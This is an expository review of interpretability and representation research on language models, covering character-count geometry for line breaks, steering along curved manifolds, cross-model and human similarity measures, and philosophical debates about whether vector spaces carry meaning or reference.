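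The team averaged the activations for each number of characters in the current line, from 1 to 150. The averages lay on a twisting curve rather than a straight line, even though a linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985. Six dimensions captured 95% of the variance in the averages.

When the team set these six dimensions to zero in one early layer, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break. In a finer test, they used a line that had reached 42 characters in a text about 50 wide, where the next word, "aluminum" with its space and full stop, needed ten. They subtracted the average activation for the true count and added the average for a different one:

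h′ = h − μ_42 + μ_c.

Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line. This is better evidence than a large push along an arbitrary direction would be, because each μ_c is an average of naturally occurring activations. The team also adjusted the count at the preceding token to keep the two counts consistent.

The curve lets an attention head compare the count with the width in a way that a straight line would not. In a simplified version, counts and widths lie on circles, with each character taking up 2°, and the head rotates the count by 10°. At 45 characters on a 50-character line, the rotated count and the width are both at 100°, so the cosine of the angle between them is 1. At 20 characters, the cosine is 0.64. The head therefore responds most strongly five characters before the end of the line, whatever the width. If count and width were single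 numbers, the head could only multiply them. At 45 characters, the product would be higher for a 60-character line (2,700) than for a 50-character line (2,250), even though the longer line has more room left.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that perform this kind of rotation with different offsets. One head gave similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left, but the combined output of several heads distinguished the two cases. In the model's later layers, the number of characters left and the length of the next word vary in perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate words that fit from words that do not. On real text, such a boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91.

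It is less clear how much the exact shape matters. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that removing an idealised helix of character counts had little effect at ordinary line widths but increased errors at greater ones. The study also trained small sets of additional weights to arrange the counts in a chosen shape. Line breaks were then off by 7.3 characters with the helix and 8.4 with an evenly spaced straight line. Training directly on line breaking reduced the error to 4.6, so neither shape captured everything the task needed. Other models may also differ from Claude, since *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* found that size alone does not determine how well a model places line breaks.

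### Rhymes, languages and positions

Character counts are convenient to study because researchers can measure the true value. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied less measurable properties in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using features from a relative of the sparse autoencoder. They gave the model a first line about someone who sees a carrot and has to "grab it", and asked for a rhyming second line. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

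This result is persuasive because the words before the rhyme fit it. Making the token "green" more likely would explain why "green" appears, but not why the model wrote a line in which it makes sense.

In the same study, the model completed prompts for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. All three prompts activated shared features for smallness and for opposites, along with features specific to each language. Replacing the features for "small" with ones for "hot" made the model answer with the word for "cold" in the language of the prompt. The model therefore uses some of the same representations in all three languages, and the output language depends partly on separate features.

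The evidence on physical space is harder to judge. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025), Tehenan, Moya and colleagues gave Llama 3.2 3B sentences such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 objects and six relations. Probes identified the relations almost perfectly. After the team projected the directions for the relations onto a few principal components, opposites such as "above" and "below" pointed in nearly opposite directions. The sum of the directions for "above" and "left" had an average cosine of about 0.99 with the direction for "above and left", but only about 0.40 in the full space. This simple geometry therefore describes only part of how the model represents these sentences.

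Tehenan and colleagues then added the vector for a relation to the activations and checked whether the output contained words for that relation. They report that the model uses the spatial subspace for its predictions. But a vector that only made the word "above" more likely would produce the same result. The evidence would be more convincing if using the vector to move the cup above the table also changed the model's answer about which object would get wet first in the rain.

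### Steering along a curve

If a concept lies on a curve, steering in a straight line can leave the curve. For example, if the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle, Monday and Thursday are 154° apart. The midpoint of the straight line between them is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre, where no day is much closer than the others. Steering around the circle instead passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

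Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, tested this on a quantity with a known true value. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. After about a hundred numbers, the model's predictions for the next one had nearly the same mean and spread as the distribution. When the mean varied between 300 and 700 and the standard deviation stayed at 100, the model's activations formed a curve.

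The team then tried to move the model's predictions from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. When they steered in a straight line towards the average activation for 700, the mean rose as intended, but the predictions became much more spread out. Steering along the curve kept the spread much closer to 100.

The model can also make wide predictions without steering. When the source switched from a mean of 300 to 700 partway through a list, the model adjusted its mean quickly, but its predictions became more spread out and took about 300 numbers to narrow again. Straight-line steering may therefore move the model into a region it also enters when it is uncertain. Even so, this steering does not achieve the aim of changing only the mean.

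Sarfati and colleagues found that steering along the difference between the probe weights for 700 and 300 also widened the spread of the model's predictions, because the best direction for reading a value from the activations may differ from the direction in which they move as the value changes. Blending the weights of probes for neighbouring values kept the spread steady, but only for means between 300 and 500. All these results concern lists of numbers, and the team leaves open whether they extend to ordinary language.

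In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared straight and curved paths for days, months, letters and ages. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the layer-28 activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They fitted a second curve to the probabilities the model normally gives to the answers. These probabilities also reflect the order of the answers, since a model that answers "Friday" puts most of the remaining probability on Thursday and Saturday.

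The team replaced the model's activation with 50 points along each path from one answer to another. On the curve, probability passed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. On the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours. Near the middle of some straight paths, unrelated tokens received more probability than any single answer did. They measured how far the resulting probabilities p were from the nearest normal ones, q, with

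d(p, q) = −log Σ_i √(p_i q_i),

which is 0 if the two are identical. Added up along the path, this distance was on average 2.8 times smaller for the curve.

| Answers | Distance, straight line | Distance, curve | Match of recovered path | Match of straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Days | 0.93 | 0.34 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
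| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The curve has a built-in advantage because it passes through the average activation for Tuesday on the way from Monday to Wednesday, and the model naturally answers "Tuesday" there. The last two columns come from a more independent test. The team started with a normal-looking sequence of output probabilities and searched for activations that would produce it, without requiring them to lie on the fitted curve. The recovered paths resembled the curve more than a straight line did, as measured by R², though for ages R² was only 0.47. The search also covered just 32 dimensions, which the team had chosen from the same activations.

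The choice of layer also limits the conclusion. Layer 28 is near the end of the 32-layer model, where an activation's position has to determine the answer fairly directly. The result shows that the circle of days matters for producing the answer, but it is compatible with the earlier finding that this model does calendar arithmetic by ordinary addition and then converts the sum into a circular arrangement.

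Wurgaft and colleagues also used a grid of unrelated words that the model had learned from its prompt. Steering along one coordinate of a fitted surface moved the predictions up or down the grid and left their horizontal position almost unchanged. So at least for some layouts, a model can use a geometry it learned a few hundred tokens earlier.

### Maps that can match anything

Allowing curves raises a problem familiar from nonlinear probes. Researchers often want to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm. They look for a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables, such as "the name mentioned twice". To test the map, they change a variable in the algorithm, use the map to make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the algorithm and the network give the same answer.

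*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map can be any function, every network matches every algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. Different inputs produce different activations, so a powerful enough map can identify the input, compute the variable itself, and select an activation that makes the network give the required answer. In experiments on sentences like the earlier one about Mary, John and the drink, such maps achieved a perfect match even for language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

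The strength of the evidence from an intervention therefore depends on how freely the researchers could choose the change, and it is not automatically stronger than evidence from a probe. A smooth curve through seven averages gives researchers far less freedom than an arbitrary neural network, but more than a straight line. As in earlier experiments, it helps to fit the same map to a model with random weights and to leave out some of the values when fitting the curve. In the comparison by Appapogu and colleagues, curves fitted without some of the days still steered the model nearly as well.

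### Words the model is ready to say

All the interventions so far begin with a property that researchers chose or a feature they found in a dictionary. One can also begin with the outputs and ask which directions tend to make the model say a particular word. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) does this for Claude models, mainly Sonnet 4.5. For each layer ℓ, the team averaged the Jacobian over a thousand prompts:

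J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t,

where t is the position of the activation and t′ is the same position or any later one. Averaging removes effects that are specific to one text and keeps the general tendency to say a word now or later.

Each token y has a "lens vector", v_y = J_ℓᵀu_y, and the dot product v_y·h indicates how strongly the activation h favours that token. In the toy model from the beginning, the lens vectors are (3, 0) and (0.5, 0). Both are zero in the second coordinate, which has no effect on the output.

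A vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has coordinates, so sums of lens vectors could reach any point in the space. The team therefore defines the J-space as the set of weighted sums of only a few lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. An activation's J-space part is the point in this set nearest to it. This part accounted for at most 10% of the variance in any layer.

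To test whether this small part affects what the model writes, the team asked the model to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the lens showed "Soccer". The team swapped the activation's coordinates along the "Soccer" and "Rugby" lens vectors and left everything perpendicular to those vectors unchanged. The model then answered "Rugby".

This is not surprising, since the team picked the lens vectors for their effect on the output. A more informative test compares two parts of the same concept's vector. The team derived a vector for each concept from the prompt "Tell me about" followed by its name, and split it into a J-space part, which typically held 6–7% of the variance, and the rest. They scaled both parts to the same size and repeated the swap with each. The new item reached the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials with the J-space part and in 5% with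 the rest, compared with 88% for the lens vectors. When the team also stopped later layers from writing the concept back into the J-space, the 5% fell to zero. Most of what a probe or an average would identify as a concept's representation therefore had almost no influence on whether the model named the concept.

The J-space also contains words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. The team told the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. As the model copied the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers, "seven" in later ones, and the next fragment of the word being copied in the last few. In roughly the first third of the model, the readings were mostly noise.

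According to Anthropic, which develops Claude, the model can use what is in the J-space for many purposes. Once "France" is there, for example, the model can give its capital, currency or continent. When the researchers blocked the J-space, Claude still spoke fluently, recalled simple facts and used correct grammar, but had difficulty with more complex reasoning. The basic version of the method can only find concepts that correspond to a single token, so some of what lies outside the J-space may be concepts that the model could put into words but the method can't detect.

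The share of variance does not measure how much of the processing happens outside the J-space, because a direction with little variance can have a large effect. Some experiments show more directly that the model uses information outside the J-space. The team gave the model an unfinished sentence whose next word had to be an adjective. As the model read the sentence, "adjective" appeared in the lens when they had asked what part of speech would come next, but not when they had asked only for the next word. The model still chose an adjective in the second case.

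## Comparing a model's space with other models' and with people's

Interventions can show that a structure belongs to the model and not just to the probe. Researchers compare the model's space with those of other models and with people's judgments of meaning to find out whether the model arranges meanings differently.

### Three measures of similarity

Coordinates can't be compared directly between models, because models often have different numbers of them, and even two training runs of the same model give different values. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, explain that training starts from random vectors, so the vector for "cat" points in a different direction after each run. But the vectors relate to one another in the same way in both runs.

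Suppose one model places three words at the toy points (3, 1), (2, 2) and (−1, 3). A second model has the same arrangement rotated by 90°, which gives (−1, 3), (−2, 2) and (−3, −1). The first word has the same coordinates in the second model as the third word has in the first model. But the cosine between the first two words is 0.89 in both models.

The usual measures therefore compare relations between items. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, calculates the similarity S of every pair of items in each space and then correlates the two lists:

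r = corr( S_A(i, j), S_B(i, j) ) over all pairs i < j.

For example, model A might give dog–cat a cosine of 0.8, dog–truck 0.2 and cat–truck 0.1, while model B gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.25. The correlation between the two sets of cosines is above 0.99, although their values differ a good deal.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) starts by subtracting each space's average vector. In its linear version, K_ij is then the dot product of items i and j in the first space, L_ij is their dot product in the second, and

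CKA = Σ K_ij L_ij / √( Σ K_ij² · Σ L_ij² ),

with the sums running over all i and j. This is the cosine similarity between the two tables of dot products, each written out as one long list.

Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) ignores how similar the items are. It finds the k nearest neighbours N(i) of each item in both spaces and averages the share they have in common:

mKNN = (1/n) Σ_i |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k.

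If three of the five nearest neighbours of "dog" are the same in both models, "dog" contributes 0.6.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. A photograph of a dog and a sentence about it both depend on the same dog, so a model of images and a model of text might arrange their representations similarly. Their evidence included the finding that language models' representations became more similar to vision models' as the language models improved. If the hypothesis is right, every capable model would arrive at the same space of meaning.

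*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that larger models can get higher scores even when their spaces have nothing in common. One reason is width, the number of coordinates d. For CKA, the chance baseline grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of items. This is partly because each diagonal entry in a table of dot products is an item's dot product with itself, which is always positive, so any two tables agree there to some extent. If all coordinates are independent random numbers with the same variance, CKA is about d/(n + d). Two unrelated spaces would then score about 0.5 on 1,000 items if each had 1,000 coordinates, and about 0.8 if each had 4,000. Real activations vary mostly in a few directions, which lowers the baseline, so researchers have to measure it for each pair of models.

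The baseline for shared neighbours is much lower and does not depend on width. With ten neighbours among 1,001 items, each neighbour in the first space has a chance of 10 in 1,000 of also being a neighbour in the second. The expected score is therefore

k/(n − 1) = 10/1,000 = 0.01.

The other reason is that deeper models have more layers to compare. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two models with 10 layers each give 100 pairs, and two with 32 layers each give 1,024. The highest of 1,024 chance scores tends to exceed the highest of 100.

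Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They pair each image with the caption of some other image, calculate the score again, and repeat this many times. If the reported score is the best over all layers, they apply the same shuffle to every layer and again take the best. They then find a threshold τ that at most about 5% of scores would exceed by chance, and rescale the original score s:

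calibrated score = max( (s − τ) / (1 − τ), 0 ).

A raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2 if τ is 0.5, but stays at about 0.6 if τ is 0.01.

The team applied this to 204 pairs of a language model and a vision model, using 1,024 captioned images. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall arrangement, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. Some global convergence may remain, since the calibrated CKA correlation is still positive. They present their hypothesis as a weaker version of the Platonic one rather than a refutation, because two spaces with the same overall arrangement would also have the same neighbours.

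### Relations and distances

CKA and shared neighbours differ in two ways. CKA covers all pairs of items, while shared neighbours covers only close pairs. CKA also depends on how similar the items in each pair are, while shared neighbours depends only on which pairs are close. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the earlier comparison could not show which difference mattered.

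They therefore needed a measure that spans the whole space but ignores distances. They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the items with the smallest total distance. A tree for n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of links that two trees have in common. The score expected by chance is 2/n, or about 0.002 for 1,024 items. After calibration, all 204 pairs of models scored significantly above chance, and agreement generally rose with model size.

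The team then gave each shared link or neighbour a weight that depends on how well the two models agree about its length:

w = exp( −|log D_A − log D_B| / τ ).

Here D_A and D_B are the distances in the two models, after adjusting for overall scale, and τ now sets how much disagreement to tolerate. If one distance is twice the other, the weight is 0.5 at τ = 1 and 0.001 at τ = 0.1. At τ = 0.1, the average score fell to 39% of its original value for neighbours and 35% for trees. Some fall is inevitable, because any mismatch lowers the weight. The scores also rose less steeply with model size as the team lowered τ, which is more informative. Models seem to converge much more on which items belong together than on how far apart those items are.

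The tree reflects local as well as global structure, because it always includes the link between each item and its nearest neighbour. Two models that agree on nearest neighbours will therefore share many links, which may partly explain why the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

### Where the shared structure could come from

The agreement between images and text is sometimes strong enough to match images to words without any paired examples. Ramidi and Scharp describe work by Schnaus and others, who looked for the assignment that made the relations between images most like the relations between words. On a standard test with ten categories, this method put 51.1% of images in the right category, compared with 10% for guessing.

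Ramidi and Scharp nevertheless reject the Platonic conclusion. People took the photographs and wrote the text, so the shared structure may reflect human brains or conditions on Earth rather than a fundamental level of reality. It may also come from the methods that produce the vectors. For language models, the statistics of text are an even simpler possible explanation, since they are enough to produce a circle of months and a rough map. Two models trained on similar text could agree because they learned the same statistics. More comparisons between models trained on human data can't show which of these explanations is right.

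### The odd-one-out task

Psychologists study how people arrange concepts by showing them three objects and asking which is least like the other two. The third object provides the context for judging how similar the other two are. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), people might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, but perhaps not if it is wine.

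From many such choices, researchers can fit a vector x to each object. The probability of pairing objects i and j, which leaves k as the odd one out, is

P = exp(x_i·x_j) / [ exp(x_i·x_j) + exp(x_i·x_k) + exp(x_j·x_k) ].

The procedure adjusts the vectors to make the actual choices likely. It keeps every coordinate at 0 or above and penalises the sum of the coordinates, so most of them end up at or near 0.

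Suppose there are two dimensions, for animals and food, and a cow is at (2, 1), cheese at (0, 2) and a dog at (2, 0). The dot products are 4 for cow and dog, 2 for cow and cheese, and 0 for dog and cheese. Cheese is the odd one out with a probability of 87%. If a hammer at (0, 0) replaces the dog, cow and cheese are paired with a probability of 79%.

Rotating all the vectors would leave every dot product unchanged, so the choices alone cannot determine the dimensions. Ruling out negative numbers and preferring zeros favours one set of axes over its rotations. These axes tend to be easy to name, but they depend partly on the assumption that each object has only a few properties that matter. Unlike Evaluation, Potency and Activity, they don't depend on scales that researchers chose, although researchers did choose the objects.

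### Dimensions from 4.7 million choices

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gave this task to ChatGPT-3.5, using names and definitions, and to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, using pictures. Each model judged the same 4.7 million triplets that people had judged in an earlier study, about 0.44% of all possible triplets of the 1,854 objects. The team kept 66 dimensions for each model to match the 66 already known from the human choices.

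| | ChatGPT-3.5 | Gemini Pro Vision | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own choices predicted by the 66 dimensions | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| Highest possible score | 65.1% | 73.8% | 67.2% |
| Dimensions that closely match a human one | 31 | 42 | – |
| Dimensions needed per object | 3–8 | 2–10 | 7–13 |

Guessing would score 33.3%. The highest possible score, or noise ceiling, is below 100% because people, and to some extent models, give different answers when the same triplet comes up again. A "close match" in the table means a correlation above 0.4. The last row gives the number of dimensions that were enough to reach 95–99% of the full set's performance.

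The models and people both had dimensions for animals, food, electronics and transport. Only people had dimensions for red, white and black, or for tubular shapes. The models divided some categories more finely, with separate dimensions for vegetables, livestock and headwear. Most of the dimensions were easy to name, whereas dimensions fitted to random representations were not interpretable. This baseline worked better than the one used for sparse autoencoders, whose latents often looked meaningful even when the network had random weights.

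The missing colour dimensions are partly a result of the set-up. ChatGPT-3.5 was given definitions, which rarely mention an object's colour, while people looked at a picture. Du and colleagues found that giving the model descriptions of the particular image brought its choices closer to people's. But Gemini was given the pictures and still had no dimension for red or black.

This method infers a space from a model's answers without inspecting its activations, and the answers and activations can imply considerably different spaces. For 48 of the objects, Du and colleagues compared the similarities implied by a model's choices with the cosines between its activations. The correlation was 0.55 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.38 in Qwen2-VL 7B, which also handles images. In Qwen2-VL, the choices matched people's judgements much better than the activations did, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.42. One possible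 reason is that answering the question involves further processing, which picks out what matters for comparing the three objects. Another is that the activations came from the part of Qwen2-VL that processes images, so they leave out anything its language layers add.

### Human choices predicted from activations

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses activations directly. The researchers gave LLaMA3-70B several descriptions, each followed by the word it defines, and then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite". They used the model's representation of the new description, from which the model has to predict "moon". Using descriptions avoids the ambiguity of words like "bat". With 24 examples in the prompt, the model predicted the right word 89% of the time.

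The team then used the similarities between these representations to predict human odd-one-out choices. The predictions were correct 52.41% of the time, compared with 43.49% for fixed word embeddings and a human ceiling of 67.67%. The activations covered a little over half of the gap between guessing (33.3%) and the ceiling, and the word embeddings covered about 30%. These figures are not comparable with the percentages for ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini above, which measure how well fitted dimensions predict a model's own choices.

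The activations did worst where people had relied on colour or texture. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) report a similar divide for about 4,400 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. Text alone may contain too little information about how things look and feel.

LLaMA3-70B's arrangement of concepts was also stable. The similarities it produced with 24 examples in the prompt had a correlation of 0.97 with those it produced with 120. Among the 67 language models in the study, those whose arrangement was closer to LLaMA3-70B's did better on tests of language and reasoning. This doesn't show that the arrangement causes the better results, because larger models trained on more data tend to have both a closer arrangement and higher scores. According to the study, models may not draw on these representations when they generate ordinary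 text.

### Does the structure change with the task?

An influential early study suggested that language models had no stable arrangement of concepts. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*, Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) measured the similarities among 15 tools and 15 reptiles and amphibians using three tasks: listing features, choosing which of two words was closer to a third, and rating pairs from 1 to 7. For people, the structure from one task accounted for 72–96% of the variance in the structure from another, even though some participants were Dutch-speaking Belgians and others Americans. For GPT-3, the structure from the ratings accounted for less than half of the variance in the structures from the other two tasks. The team concluded that GPT-3 might lack a coherent conceptual core.

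The test used only 30 concepts from two very different groups, so much of the agreement in the human data may reflect the difference between tools and reptiles. The models are also several generations old. GPT-3's ratings of pairs didn't match the other results, but newer models do better at this task. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* reports that ratings from GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 have a structure close to that of human ratings, although the models barely reproduced the differences between individual people. This result covers only one task, so it doesn't show that the structure stays the same across tasks.

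Inferring a "core" from answers is also open to question, because a task can be a poor measure of a stable structure. *From Associations to Activations* (Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) tested this in eight language models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 5,000 common nouns. In the forced-choice task, a model picked the two nouns most closely related to a given noun from a list of 16. Over 313 rounds, each noun was compared with every other noun once. In the free-association task, the model listed five words it associated with a noun, and repeated this 126 times for each noun. Two nouns counted as similar if they led to similar answers.

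The team used RSA to compare these similarities with the cosines between the model's activations. The table shows the correlations, averaged over models, layers and ways of prompting.

| Compared with a model's activations | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Activations of the seven other models | 0.74 |
| Its own forced choices | 0.43 |
| Fixed word embeddings (FastText) | 0.20 |
| Its own free associations | 0.18 |
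| Activations of BERT | 0.11 |

The same model therefore seems to have a different structure depending on the task, even when researchers compare both sets of answers with the same activations. Both tasks gave just over 600 usable answers per noun, and Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the gap to how these answers are distributed. Forced choice compares each noun with all the others, while free associations are spread over a huge vocabulary, so most pairs of nouns share few of them. If so, disagreement between tasks is weak evidence that a model has no stable arrangement. GPT-3 might still lack one, since people's answers agreed across three tasks that also differed in how answers were distributed.

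Comparing nearest neighbours gave a similar result. A model's forced choices and its activations shared 20% of the five nearest neighbours and 29% of the nearest 200. These overlaps are far above the 0.1% and 4% expected by chance, but most of the neighbours still differ.

### What is particular to one model

The activations of other models predicted a model's geometry much better than its own answers did (the first figure in the table). The comparison is not quite fair, because activations from seven models are a more direct and less noisy measure than lists of chosen words. The agreement between models was about 0.8 when each noun appeared in a short fixed prompt, but 0.57 when the team averaged over 50 ordinary sentences.

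Schiekiera and colleagues also tried to predict the similarities between nouns they had left out of the fitting. Word embeddings, BERT and the other models together explained 56.9% of the variance. Adding the model's own answers raised this to 58.7%, so the answers contain only a little information specific to the model. The remaining 41% isn't necessarily a distinctive view of meaning, because the team averaged the other models over all their layers and so lost whatever changes from one layer to the next.

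There is more evidence from vision models about what the model-specific part contains. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (2026) breaks down the representations of 162 models into dimensions and measures how consistently each dimension reappears in other models. The more consistent half of a model's dimensions predicted 42% of human odd-one-out choices, and the other half predicted 37%, where guessing would give 33%. The dimensions specific to one model were harder for people to interpret and had more to do with low-level visual properties. They could be accidents of training or distinctions that the model uses and people don't. Either would lower agreement with people, so measuring that agreement can't show which they are.

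## Whether such a space amounts to understanding

Most of the measurements so far describe how points inside a model relate to each other, to another model's points or to the model's output. Whether these relations amount to understanding depends on what understanding requires, which specialists disagree about. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half of whom agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

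### The octopus on the telegraph line

The best-known argument against this view comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. They call the observable side of language, such as marks on a page, its form. Meaning is a relation

M ⊆ E × I,

a set of pairs (e, i) in which e is an expression and i is something a speaker can use e to communicate. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns an actual window. To understand e is to recover i from it. A model trained only to predict text never receives the second half of any pair, so they argue that it cannot learn the relation.

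In their thought experiment, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it learns to predict how one of them replies to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying in that person's place. It can manage small talk, and when the other islander describes her new coconut catapult, it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" and she supplies the meaning herself. But when a bear attacks and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help, because it cannot connect the words to objects.

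The last part is a prediction about behaviour, and it has not held up well. Bender and Koller sent the bear message to GPT-2, a model from 2019, and got a useless reply, but Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that newer models often answer such requests plausibly. They therefore retell the story with an octopus that might never be found out, but whose messages still seem to have no meaning of their own. No test of behaviour could count against this version. Bender and Koller had already made a similar allowance for translation. They wrote that if a system trained on unpaired texts in two languages translated as well as one trained on actual translations, this might mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

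The argument covers only systems trained purely to predict text. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some aspects of meaning from data that go beyond form, such as labels for whether one sentence follows from another. Most current chatbots also learn from people's judgements of their answers, and many learn from images, so the argument doesn't apply directly to them.

Bender and Koller think similarity between vectors only weakly reflects meaning. A probe could test whether a model's activations distinguish "It's cold in here" as a remark from the same words as a request to shut the window. Even a perfect score would not show whether the model had recovered the speaker's intent or only the contexts in which people make such requests.

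### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object that the octopus argument assumes without proof that meaning depends on reference, the link between a word and the thing it stands for. People understand "justice" although there is no object to point to, and "aphid-sized accordion" although no such thing exists. Even for ordinary objects, reference seems secondary. A postage stamp could be made of glass or be larger than a house. It is a stamp roughly because someone pays for it and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. The concept depends on the concepts of payment, letters and delivery, and changes if any of them changes.

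According to conceptual role theory, a word's meaning lies largely in how internal states relate to each other. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that whether a model has meanings cannot be determined from its training data or objective. One has to examine the relations between its internal states, so the geometry of those states is direct evidence on the question.

Piantadosi and Hill compare learning these relations from text to reconstructing the geometry of a dynamical system with many dimensions, which is sometimes possible from measurements of just one variable over time. Text is a similarly limited record of how people use concepts. The comparison shows that intuition is a poor guide to what a learner could recover from text, but it doesn't prove that text contains enough to learn these relations.

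Comparing the similarities between words in a model with those in people tests part of the theory that a concept's meaning is its role among other concepts. That role also includes which inferences the concept supports. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't show that every robin is a bird but not the reverse. Interventions test inference better. When putting "France" into a model's activations changes its answers about the capital, the currency and the continent together, the model is using several of the concept's relations at once.

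A network of relations might also fit more than one set of things. Twelve months arranged in a circle have the same structure as the twelve hours on a clock face. Piantadosi and Hill hold that the right relations let one work out what a word refers to, and for months, links to words like "ski" and "beach" would help. Bender and Koller's second thought experiment would test this disagreement. They imagine a system that has learned from English text and a huge collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and must then answer questions about a picture. They call the test ridiculous because text without any sign of what speakers intend contains no information about what the words refer to.

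The experiment by Schnaus and others, which matched images to words without any paired examples, suggests that the relations between words contain some of the information needed to connect words to things. Neither model made the connection by itself, because the researchers chose the categories of images and an outside procedure did the matching.

No measurement can show that conceptual role theory is the right account of meaning, or how much of a concept's role is enough for meaning. Piantadosi and Hill expect the answer to be a matter of degree. They treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role. For example, "water" meant something before anyone knew its chemical composition, and learning the composition enriched that meaning. They accept that the octopus lacks other parts of the role, such as what a coconut looks like.

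### What could connect vectors to things

Coelho Mollo and Millière agree with Bender and Koller that reference matters, but think a model trained on text can have it. The vector grounding problem, as they call it, is whether a model's vectors are about anything outside language. Adding a camera doesn't solve this problem by itself, because linking the vector for "dog" to a vector for pictures of dogs only links one representation to another.

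The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, possibly through a long causal chain, and a process of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. Hearts, for example, have the function of pumping blood because past hearts helped animals survive by pumping it.

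The first condition is fairly easy to meet. People who wrote about uranium had some connection to it, even if only through other people, and a model trained on their texts is connected to it through them. Most people can make statements about enriched uranium without ever having come into contact with it. *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises a related argument by Mandelkern and Linzen that people can refer to the mathematician Peano because they belong to a community that uses his name, and that language models may inherit reference in much the same way.

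The second condition is harder to meet, since next-token prediction rewards a model for matching text, whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main argument concerns later training. If people compare pairs of answers and prefer the more accurate one, and training makes such answers more likely, then internal states that help produce true answers persist because of the information they carry about the world. Carrying that information remains their function even when the model makes mistakes, just as pumping remains the function of a diseased heart. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that next-token prediction alone may be enough in some domains, such as games with strict rules.

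Grindrod finds it odd that Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument makes whether a model's states are about anything depend on a relatively marginal stage of training, when the model's abilities come mostly from the earlier stage. They reply that producing impressive output is separate from referring to things, since quite simple animals have states that refer. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that only a direct link to things in the world would solve the problem, but argues that it remains unsolved. A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post about the paper objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that more complicated causal links change nothing in principle. This objection assumes a stronger claim than Coelho Mollo and Millière make, since they say explicitly that having states with content doesn't entail understanding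 language or having a mind.

A probe with good baselines can test whether a state carries information, but testing for selection requires checkpoints from training. Concept Energy, which measures how much of the training pressure falls on a concept's directions, comes fairly close to such a test. Researchers could measure it while a model learns from preferences for accurate answers, and preferences for a particular writing style would make a good control.

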